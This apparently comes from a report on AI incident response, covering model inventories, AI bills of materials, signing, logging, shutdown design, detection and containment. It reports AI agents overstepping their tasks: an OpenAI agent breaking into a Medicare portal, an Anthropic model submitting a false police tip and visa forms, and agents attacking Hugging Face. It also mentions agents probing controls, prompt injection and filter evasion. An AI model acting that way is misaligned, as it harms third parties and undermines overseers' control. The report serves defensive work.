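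Abraham and colleagues' second case, deepfakes, shows how much the choice of phase depends on judgement. The full six-phase rules put recent deepfake incidents in the "mitigated" endemic phase, but they chose "unmitigated" because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level.

They also found that a correct diagnosis may not help if nobody can act on it. Uber suspended its self-driving programme after a fatal crash in 2018, but no company can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have copied. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT is closer to the Uber case because OpenAI could replace the model for everyone, which a provider can't do once people have downloaded its model.

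### The reply from incident response

Supporters of the cyber lifecycle can reply that much of this criticism applies to an older version. In Revision 3, improvement is continuous, so a team following it could change the prompt before finishing its investigation, as OpenAI did.

Security teams also deal with attacks whose start they don't know. An intruder may remain in a network for months before anyone notices, and responders work out the timeline afterwards. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company discovering that attackers have exploited its AI assistant through prompt injection for three weeks. The paper recommends extending the existing response programme rather than rebuilding it, and linking the records of separate actions to reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single event.

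Adding up small incidents is not new either. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes that DORA, an EU regulation for the financial sector, requires firms to aggregate related technology incidents with the same root cause. Security analysts also use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, to link minor observations to a single serious campaign.

This reply deals well with unclear starts and overlapping phases, but it is less convincing on harm that is visible only in aggregate. An intrusion has a beginning, even if nobody has found it yet, and it often leaves traces that a team can look for on other machines. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, usually cannot tell whether bias was the reason. DORA's rule also applies to incidents that a firm has already recognised and traced to a shared cause, which is hard to do with a slightly biased model.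 Meghnagi and colleagues define AI security incidents only as attacks, so a team using their categories would have no place to record the bias.

Some of the evidence also lies outside the organisation. A provider can measure how often its chatbot endorses delusions, but doctors and families see what happens to the user. Continuous improvement under Revision 3 can't act on evidence the provider never receives, so reporting schemes like those for drugs would add evidence that an internal process lacks.

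Surveillance and the lifecycle can work together. When monitoring or outside reports showed that a harm had crossed a threshold, the provider would declare an incident and respond in the usual way. Closing the incident would still be difficult. A provider can declare recovery complete for a particular model version, but a harm that continues at a low rate needs a person responsible for it and a date for the next review.

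## What has to be in place before an AI incident

An organisation's response to an AI incident depends on work it did before anything failed. Responders can't withdraw a tool they don't know about, and an alert threshold is no use if nobody has measured how the system normally behaves. Much of the preparation resembles asset management, the routine task of recording what an organisation runs and who is responsible for it. New entries in the existing records may be enough for some parts of an AI system, but for others the organisation may have to build something it has never needed before, such as a way to stop an agent halfway through a task.

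### Four tasks for one system

In his slides for the NIST workshop, *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services writes that the teams that respond fastest to incidents involving AI don't have more tools or more people, but have prepared differently. He advises choosing one AI system and doing four things:

1. List its non-human identities, meaning the accounts, keys and tokens with which software, not a person, logs in to other systems.
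2. Map its data from end to end, including training pipelines, retrieved documents, inputs, outputs and feedback loops, and note how sensitive the data is.
3. Describe how it fails, what drift would look like, and where a compromise could pass for normal behaviour.
4. Draw up one containment decision tree, showing what the team can isolate without breaking the live service, and what it would cost to do nothing.

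Preparing for an AI incident includes listing accounts and mapping data, as a security team would for a payroll system. It also includes describing how the model fails, which is less familiar work because someone has to measure the model's ordinary behaviour first. The decision tree is useful only if the switches it refers to exist.

Saul gives no figures to support his claim about the fastest teams, and reliable figures on how many organisations have such plans are hard to find.

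### What a model inventory has to record

A responder needs an inventory with enough detail to reconstruct what was running when a bad answer went out, and to find anything else that could fail for the same reason. An inventory written for an auditor might say only "support assistant, low risk." The invented entry below describes the retailer's assistant.

| Field | Sample entry | Use in an incident |
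|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers questions about orders; pays refunds up to £50 | Estimating the possible harm |
| Owner | Head of customer support; on-call engineer for the website | Finding who decides and who acts |
| Model | Rented; version dated 12 June; no fine-tune | Reporting a fault to the provider; finding other products on the same version |
| System prompt | Version 41, installed 3 September; version 40 on file | Checking whether an edit caused the fault |
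| Data sources | Help pages, copied nightly; order database | Tracing a false statement |
| Memory | Notes on returning customers, kept for 90 days | Finding bad entries |
| Tools | Order lookup; refund payment | Knowing what to withdraw |
| Credentials | Read-only key for orders; payment token that lasts an hour | Knowing what to revoke |
| Dependants | Mobile app; weekly refunds report | Predicting what a shutdown would break |
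| Fallback | Refund questions go to staff; last tested 14 August | Keeping the service going |

The model version is easy to record incorrectly. Providers often offer a fixed name for one version and a moving name that always points to the newest. If the retailer records only the moving name, nobody can tell later which version gave the answer.

In Saul's experience, credentials are the entries most likely to be missing from the inventories responders use. AI systems create service accounts, keys and trust relationships between agents that nobody records there. When one of these accounts is compromised, the team can't work out the blast radius or which part of the business relied on the account. Saul recommends that every such identity have a human owner and a tested procedure for revoking it.

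The inventory also has to keep past versions of each full entry. The system prompt might change three times in a day, and the responder needs the version that was in use when the failure occurred. A spreadsheet updated quarterly won't provide that, so the software that deploys a new prompt or model should record the change automatically. Even with this requirement, a model inventory is ordinary asset management.

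### AI bills of materials

The retailer can describe its own prompt, but it didn't make the model. The usual tool for documenting components from other suppliers is a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a product contains. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) extends that list to models and datasets, and there are two main candidates for its format.

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added one set of fields for AI models and another for datasets. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, describe how a working group cut 103 candidate fields to 20 for AI, five of them required, and 18 for datasets, six of them required. The group kept the required set small because it preferred a list that people would fill in to a comprehensive one. The AI profile covers:

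- provenance, such as identifiers, versions and licences
- the type of model, its domain and its evaluation metrics
- training data sources, configurations and resource use
- limitations, safety considerations and evidence of compliance.

The dataset profile covers where data came from, how someone collected and processed it, its intended uses, known biases and any sensitive content.

CycloneDX, whose version 1.7 is now Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), has similar fields. The most useful for a responder is "ancestors", which names the models that the current one derives from. The sample in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a text-to-speech model built on version 0.9.0 of a base model. If the base model turned out to be faulty, a team could search its bills of materials for everything derived from it. But the sample gives the version of the training data only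 as "SNAPSHOT", so an investigator wouldn't know which copy of the data to examine.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 minimum elements for such a list, in seven clusters covering the list itself, the system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The elements include lineage, hashes of the model and data, and the flow of data between components. They are voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that parallel duties under the EU AI Act will bind companies once they take effect.

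These elements overlap with the retailer's inventory but can't replace it. None is specifically for the deployer's system prompt, its live credentials or the person authorized to switch the system off. The group also considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which would help responders judge the impact of a compromise, but left it out because jurisdictions may treat it differently. Anyone without access to the model file, including every deployer that rents a model, has to record its hash as unknown.

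#### How complete they are

SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) said that adoption had been slow and that many AI-BOMs were incomplete or inaccurate. The largest recent measurement is by Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They used an OWASP tool to generate AI-BOMs from the public pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool gave them an average completeness score of 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7.

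Every generated list contained the model's name and version. After that, the gaps were large:

| Information | Share of AI-BOMs |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

These figures show how much a tool can extract from public pages, and the lists that vendors write for their customers could be better. The tool may also have missed some information. Fields such as intended use and evaluation metrics were empty in all 97,940 lists, but it seems very unlikely that no page mentioned them. The fields that Erfan and colleagues report also don't include ancestors, so a responder might not be able to trace a fault to a base model even if the list had a high score.

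An AI-BOM helps a team find which systems share a suspect component, but someone has to test the component to learn whether it caused the failure. Even a perfect AI-BOM would not explain why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI knew every component of the sycophantic GPT-4o update before releasing it, and a list of them would not have shown how they would act together.

### What a valid signature proves

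Responders also need to know that the model on the server is the one on the list, and model signing helps with this. The publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the full set of hashes with a private key. Anyone who downloads the model computes the hashes again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the files came from someone who controls the key, and nobody has altered them since they were signed. Sigstore, a signing framework described in *Sentry* (2025), also links the signature to the signer's login identity and records it in a log.

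A valid signature on the model files in use can save time in an investigation, because it makes tampering after signing an unlikely explanation. Like a matching hash, it doesn't show that the model behaves well, since the signature would still be valid if an attacker had poisoned the training data.

Model signatures also have to be checked when a serving platform downloads a model. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing those signatures at download is still manual. An organisation could therefore have signed models and never notice that a server had loaded an altered one.

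Converting the model creates a larger gap. Many people run a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A third party often makes this copy. The original publisher's signature doesn't cover it, and the third party's signature shows who made it but not whether it is faithful to the original.

Repeating the conversion and comparing the results byte for byte would provide an independent check. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None of the 198 with usable files recorded everything needed for that check. All omitted the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, for which GGUF has no field.

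The copies may be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories whose publishers had disclosed most of the inputs. With only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the main format they tested. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact quantisation recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. The problem is therefore largely one of record-keeping, and publishers could fix much of it. But an exact match would still prove only that the publisher had converted the model honestly.

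The Coalition for Secure AI recommends adopting signing in stages, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025). An organisation first checks that files are unaltered, then links signatures into a chain that records lineage, and finally adds signed statements about the model and rules that depend on those statements. Each conversion adds work because every new version of a model needs a new signature, and a large model's files can exceed a terabyte, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). A company that rents its model can skip this work, but it has to trust the provider's version name.

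### Logs that can answer an investigator's questions

Inventories and signatures describe the system, but not what it did on a particular afternoon. "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist", Saul writes of this evidence, and he finds that customers often don't have it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body that advises smaller organisations among others, recommends that users of language models record:

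- each prompt and output, with the session, the time and the version of the system prompt
- the documents that the software retrieved, and any that it blocked
- every tool call, with its parameters, its result and whether a person approved it
- changes to permissions, plugins, guardrails and model versions.

Prompts often contain personal information, so keeping them creates a risk. The centre suggests storing a redacted copy, or a hash with the time, user and model. A hash is a poor substitute for the text because an investigator can only use it to confirm that a user sent a prompt she already has. She can't turn it back into text, so she can't use it to discover an injected instruction that nobody has seen before. Encrypting the full text and limiting who may open it would usually be a better compromise.

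Saul advises keeping logs for at least the average time it takes to detect a failure, starting with the most important systems. The average may be too short for the failures that take longest to detect. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

Official logging requirements are mostly general. US federal civilian agencies must meet those in M-26-14, a White House budget office memorandum. In August 2026, CISA published an architecture to help them comply and encouraged operators of critical infrastructure to measure themselves against it, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. NIST is considering an update to SP 800-92, its log management guide, that would cover AI model lifecycle events, model provenance and forensic evidence, MeriTalk reports.

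Logging requires more than asset management. Someone has to build software that captures a prompt together with the retrieved documents and the tool calls that followed, and store the records where an agent can't alter them.

### Designing a way to switch the system off

Every guide tells organisations to be able to stop an AI system. A single off switch technically meets that advice, but people may hesitate to use it if it stops too much. Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 3,000 conversations a day, of which 300 concern refunds, and a member of staff can handle 40. Sending only the refund questions to people takes eight staff, while switching off the whole assistant takes 75. If the retailer has 20 people available, it can sustain the partial shutdown indefinitely, but in a full shutdown they could handle only 800 of the 3,000 daily conversations. The retailer therefore needs separate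 switches for the refund tool, the retrieval store, the memory and the whole assistant, and engineers have to build them in advance.

A badly chosen switch can also do damage. Saul warns that containment sometimes causes more harm than the attacker did. Killing an agent can corrupt the records it was updating, restoring an old model can break services that depend on the new one, and isolating a retrieval store can take down the live product. At the retailer, an agent that stops between marking an order as refunded and sending the money would leave a customer unpaid with no sign of a problem. A safer design finishes or reverses the refund before stopping, but stops regardless once a time limit is reached.

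#### Who may use it

Saul suggests that who can approve a shutdown should depend on how the shutdown would affect the business, as well as on the technical severity of the incident. The retailer might let any on-call engineer disable refunds without asking, since that does little harm to the business and is easy to undo, but reserve the full shutdown for the head of customer support. It also needs a rule for when she doesn't answer her phone, because otherwise the most serious incidents would get the slowest response.

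Some shutdowns should need no approval. According to The Vanguard USA, the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call for policies on shutting agents down when they misbehave, when a control fails, or when a monitor breaks or shows signs of tampering. That is sensible for an agent under test, because stopping it disrupts little. But a shop that shut down its customer service agent whenever a monitoring tool crashed would soon disable the rule. It could instead withdraw the agent's refund tool until the monitor was working again and leave the rest running.

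#### What the law requires

Some companies are already legally required to have an emergency stop. EU rules on algorithmic trading (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) require investment firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, whether or not the software that placed them uses AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further, requiring that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The US practices are voluntary.

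#### How to test it

A tabletop exercise can show whether people agree on who decides. Saul wants the owners of the affected business to take part alongside the engineers, because security staff may not know what a shutdown would break. The retailer can only find out whether the shutdown switch works by using it, preferably on a quiet morning with a test refund in progress. The team would measure the time from the shutdown order to the assistant's last action, look for half-finished payments, and check that refund questions reach staff who know how to handle them.

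The test should include credentials, since some access tokens keep working until they expire, even after someone disables the associated account. It should also include the fallback model. The provider may have retired the version the retailer planned to return to, or the current system prompt may work badly with it.

Tests of an agent's controls have to allow for the fact that the agent may look for ways around them. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before an organisation relies on them. They add that AI systems should do this only where actions outside their task couldn't harm critical systems, since an agent told to break out of its limits may succeed.

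## Detecting a failure and finding out whom it reached

It can take months for someone to notice that an AI system has failed, and good logs and tested switches don't help until then. Responders then have to work out how far the failure spread. The company that made the model, the one that resold it and the one that built a product on it may each have a different part of the information they need.

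### Signals at five layers

The table shows what responders might find at each of five layers of an AI system in two invented failures. In one, the retailer's assistant misreads a correct refund page and promises money it shouldn't. In the other, a research agent breaks into somebody else's website.

| Layer | What responders can examine | False refund promise | Break-in by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
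| Model | Prompts, answers, written reasoning | An answer that contradicts the policy | Reasoning about how to get round a block |
| Harness | Retrieved documents, tool calls, errors | The right page, retrieved normally | Several refused requests, then an odd command |
| Host | Programs, files, hardware faults | Nothing unusual | New scripts on the agent's machine |
| Network | Destinations and volume of traffic | Nothing unusual | Traffic to an unapproved address |
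| Identity | Logins, access tokens, permissions | Nothing unusual | A login with somebody else's password |

The refund failure is visible only in the content of the answer. Conventional monitoring mostly checks other things, such as whether a request succeeded, how long it took, where the traffic went and whether a file matches known malware. The false promise passes all of these checks because it arrives on time from an authorised system. To catch it, a person or a program has to compare the promise with the refund policy, which an ordinary network monitor doesn't have.

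The agent leaves more traces, but each type has a weakness. Its written reasoning may rest on a mistake. In a September 2026 report on break-ins during security tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. A reviewer who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the agent was attacking a simulation. Network logs show the true destination, but an unfamiliar address is weak evidence of a failure if the agent's job is to browse the web. Identity logs record nothing if the agent gets in without logging in.

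### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Even a provider that controls every layer of its system can struggle to recognise a failure. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the model, not to the model's weights.

- **Routing.** From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September.
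- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on some servers. The model occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious syntax errors in code. This affected two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until engineers reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Word selection.** A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and software then picks from the likeliest. On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new code for this step. It exposed a hidden fault in a shortcut for finding the likeliest words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault affected a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Engineers reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

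In December 2024, engineers found that the software occasionally dropped the most probable word, and they installed a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the word-selection fault in the shortcut.

Anthropic does not say what share of requests the corrupted output or the word-selection fault affected. Its figures for the routing fault changed during the investigation. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a status notice that the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with more impact from 29 August. That was accurate for most of the month but gave customers little idea of how many requests were affected in the worst hour. Anthropic also expanded the list of affected models, adding Opus 3 to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), only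 on 12 September.

#### Why the evaluations and complaints didn't help

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group of users. None of these detected the problems users were reporting. According to the postmortem, this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer could miss an earlier fault. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary a good deal by chance.

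Complaints were hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, at different rates. Many users saw problems while others saw none. At first the reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, after complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. Privacy controls also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

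An average can hide a fault, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose misconfigured servers give bad answers to 10% of the requests misrouted to them, and healthy servers never give bad answers. An automatic checker flags 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the share of all answers flagged rises from 3% to 3.07%, which nobody would notice. Sorting the flagged answers by server would reveal the fault, because the checker flags 11.7% of the answers from the misconfigured servers.

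Anthropic's remedies include evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones and continuous quality evaluations on live systems. These are the right changes for the routing fault, which a test on a correctly configured server could not have found. They should work best if the company also breaks down the results by server and by recent change.

### Why a replay can look healthy

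A responder's natural first step is to send the same prompt again, but a rare failure may take hundreds of attempts to reproduce. If each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of failing, there is a 45% chance of seeing no failure in 100 attempts (0.992^100). It takes 373 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Repeated attempts to reproduce a failure may not be independent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a misconfigured server had answered a request, the same server would probably handle the follow-ups. Some users therefore got several bad answers in a row, and a responder whose test session started on a healthy server could have kept getting good answers.

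The word-selection fault was harder to reproduce. It occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the hardware processes together), and could also depend on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. A customer could not have recreated those conditions by replaying a prompt exactly. Anthropic's engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. That was reasonable, because undoing a software change did little harm compared with leaving a possible fault in place.

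Replaying an agent's task can also repeat the damage. If an agent submitted a false form to a real website, running the task again might submit another, so investigators need a copy of the website or a harness that blocks the final step. A replay that doesn't reproduce the failure is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and the same limits apply to tests after a fix.

### Estimating how many answers went wrong

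Once responders know which version or server was at fault, they can estimate the number of bad answers:

bad answers = requests × share served by the faulty version × failure rate on that version

When the share changes over time, they do this for each period and add the results. The example below uses the dates and the 0.8% from Anthropic's routing fault. The volume, the later share and the failure rate are invented, because the company hasn't published them.

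| Period | Requests (10 million a day) | Share misrouted | Failure rate | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–28 August | 240 million | 0.8% | 10% | 192,000 |
| 29 August–3 September | 60 million | 5% | 10% | 300,000 |
| Total | 300 million | | | 492,000 |

The last six days account for most of the harm. They are also the least certain part of the estimate, because the postmortem gives the share for the worst hour but no average. The total would be 240,000 if the share had stayed at 0.8%, and 1,152,000 if every hour had been as bad as the worst. The share was simpler to work out for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because every ChatGPT user of that model had the faulty version once the rollout finished.

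Responders usually have to estimate the failure rate from a sample. If they read 200 answers from the faulty servers and find 20 bad ones, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 15%, which would mean roughly 300,000 to 740,000 bad answers in total. If they find none in 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Responders also have to decide what to do about failures that would have happened anyway. If the faulty version gets 10% of answers wrong and the healthy version gets 4% wrong, the fault caused only six percentage points of the errors. Subtracting the 4% makes sense when judging the fault, but not when deciding whom to tell, because a customer with a wrong answer needs to know about it whatever the cause.

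The formula counts answers, and the share of people affected can be very different. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period of the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This figure can be so far above 0.8% because heavy users send many requests. Someone who sent 50, each with an independent 0.8% chance of misrouting, would have a 33% chance of at least one going wrong. Stickiness concentrates the bad answers on fewer people. An organisation that reports only the share of requests can make an incident sound much smaller than it was for its users.

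### From the provider to the customer

Suppose the retailer rents its model through a cloud reseller, and the provider makes a routing mistake like Anthropic's. For ten days, 2% of the retailer's requests go to misconfigured servers, where the model misreads the refund policy one time in ten. The assistant has 300 refund conversations a day, or 3,000 over the ten days. About 60 go to the wrong servers, and about six customers get a false promise.

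Nobody in the chain can find those six people alone. Contracts vary, but the records might be divided like this:

| Party | Records | Whom it can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Changes to the model and servers; which server handled each request | The reseller, and deployers who buy directly |
| Cloud reseller | The account, time, region and model version for each request | The deployer; the provider |
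| Deployer | Conversations, system prompt, retrieved pages, customers' contact details | Its customers; the reseller |
| End user | The answer, and what she did because of it | The deployer |

When a customer complains, the retailer checks the refund page and its system prompt, finds both correct, and reports one strange answer to the reseller. The reseller may have no other complaint like it. Only the provider can see that requests from many businesses went to the same servers, but it may not have the text of the conversations and almost certainly doesn't know the customers' names. So the provider has to warn customers through the reseller and the retailer.

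A shared request number would make it much easier to find the affected customers. If the provider attaches one to every answer, and the reseller and retailer both keep it, the provider can send a list of the misrouted requests. The retailer then reads about 60 conversations to find the six customers. Without the list, it has to read 3,000 or write to everyone who asked about a refund. A deployer should ask for shared request numbers in its contract, because it can't reconstruct them later.

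General announcements are a poor substitute because exposure can differ widely between platforms. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud services that resell Claude, and affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults didn't reach either service. A company using Bedrock that took 16% as its worst case would have overestimated its exposure almost ninetyfold. But Bedrock customers waited longest for the repair. According to the postmortem, that rollout ended on 18 September, a day after Anthropic marked the incident as resolved in its incident log.

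An agent can also affect people outside this chain. The owner of a website the agent visits, for example, has no contract with the provider, no request number and often no reason to suspect that an AI system was involved.

### Failures that took months to find

Two such cases came to light in September and October 2026. The Australian dates below come from documents tabled in parliament, and the Philadelphia dates from a police statement.

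| | Australian Medicare portal | Philadelphia police website |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 19 June | 18 July |
| The company finds out | By 12 August (54 days) | 28 September (72 days) |
| The company tells the organisation | 10 September (29 days more) | 7 October (9 days more) |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

#### The Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The article says the break-in happened between about 4 and 5am on 19 June, Australian time. TechRadar's 84-day total is based on 18 June, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave.

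OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by email that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without using a private account or password. A review of logins would therefore have found nothing. The agent did leave other traces when it listed files on the server and created a small test file there. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems missed the breach.

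OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then sent an email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after the email. A named contact on each side could have saved about a week, but most of the delay came before the email was sent. OpenAI took at least 29 days to send it after recording the incident, which is particularly hard to justify.

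The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence the agent had accessed patient records. The government also checked three other websites that the company's agents may have visited, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those visits appeared "entirely normal".

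#### The false police tip

Claude Haiku 4.5, a model Anthropic was running, filled in a form on a Philadelphia website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched a description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

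At the network layer, the AI model's submission of a false homicide tip was an ordinary visit to a public website. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. That prevented harm, but probably also meant that nobody read the tip and wondered who had sent it. The police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the date Anthropic says it discovered the incident, and calls the delay "unacceptable".

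Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including a model submitting a sensitive form. The company says that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and doesn't name the organisations. According to a BBC report summarised in *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), the US State Department said that an Anthropic agent had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

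#### Searching old records

In both cases the developer discovered the failure months later. Victims sometimes notice first. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing, roughly a week after the escape, according to the law firm Lowenstein. But a victim has much less to notice when an agent takes a few file names or submits one form than when it carries out a large attack.

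A search of old records finds failures only in the records its designers include. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests that it believed involved internet access. It found three break-ins, the earliest from April. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the scan missed a separate batch, and that a wider scan found a fourth break-in, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts for closer review, partly using its own models. Reading the flagged transcripts at a minute each would have taken people more than 150,000 hours.

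Monitoring agents while they work would shorten these delays. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute is adding real-time monitoring to its security tests to detect and block malicious agents. That should help with break-ins, which look suspicious at several layers, but it might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip. A monitor that enforced only the agent's written instructions could have let the form through, because nobody had thought to prohibit it.

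## Containing a deployed language model that misbehaves

A security team can isolate a compromised server by disconnecting it while the other servers keep running. A language model is harder to isolate because its provider runs identical copies on many machines. If the fault is in the weights, every copy has it, so the provider would have to disconnect all the machines, which would cut off every product built on the model. Providers therefore need measures short of shutting the model down.

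In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out the first full scheme for containing a misbehaving deployed model, having found very little public work on the subject. They were mainly concerned with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of their measures also suit smaller failures. The measures fall into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its features, restrictions on its uses, and shutdown. Developers can combine them and automate some. The surrounding process closely follows Revision 2 of the NIST guide, so the scheme is another extension of the cyber lifecycle.

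### Seven levers, from mild to severe

The table covers the main measures available today. The speeds are rough, and assume that the provider has already built the controls.

| Lever | Speed | Main cost | How it can fail | Can a deployer that rents the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Minutes for a simple rule; days or weeks to train a new classifier | Blocks harmless answers | Users get round it by rewording or encoding | Yes, in its own product |
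| System-prompt change | Minutes to hours | Side effects on other answers | The model ignores or misapplies the instruction | Yes, for its own prompt |
| Disabling a feature or tool | Minutes | Stops work that needs the feature | The fault lies elsewhere | Yes, in its own product |
| Rate and account limits | Minutes | Slows or excludes honest users | Harm continues more slowly; banned users come back | Yes, for its own customers |
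| Restricting access to certain groups | Minutes, if the provider knows who its users are | Everyone else loses the service | An approved user, or someone using his account, does the harm | Yes, for its own customers |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Hours to a day or more | Loses improvements; may break products adapted to the new version | The earlier version has the same fault | Only if the provider still offers that version |
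| Full withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Stops every product that depends on the model | Copies outside the provider's control keep running | Only from its own product |

#### Filters and prompts

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It is often a classifier, a smaller AI model trained to recognise harmful content. Some classifiers also check the user's request. The provider can add a filter without changing the main model.

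Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so a filter with a small error rate can still block mostly harmless requests. Suppose that 100 out of a million daily requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

A change to the system prompt can affect a whole product at once, which is why OpenAI tried it first on the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But the model may not follow the new instruction, or may apply it where nobody intended. Editing the prompt of the provider's own chat app also has no effect on products whose developers wrote their own prompts.

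#### Features and users

A provider can switch off web browsing, image generation or access to a tool. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest limiting how much text a model can take into account, or resetting a conversation after a set number of messages. Resets might help with harms that build up over long conversations, although O'Brien and colleagues doubt whether their measures would work against gradual social harms in general.

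Rate limits reduce the number of bad answers per hour but don't make any one answer safer, so they mostly give the company time to respond. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company lets customers send many more prompts per hour, and some use the extra capacity to run agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. It takes several months to identify the culprits and lift the limit.

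Exempting a list of approved customers can make harsher restrictions less disruptive, but attackers can exploit the exemption. In another hypothetical case, attackers are extracting dangerous biological information from a model faster than its developer can patch the filters. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected but decides against it because the attackers could break into their accounts.

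A developer can restrict a misused feature to paying customers, who are simple to separate from other users. xAI did this with Grok's image generation on 9 January 2026, after people had used the chatbot to make sexualised images of others without consent. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day. Charging for a feature reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but a paying customer can still misuse it.

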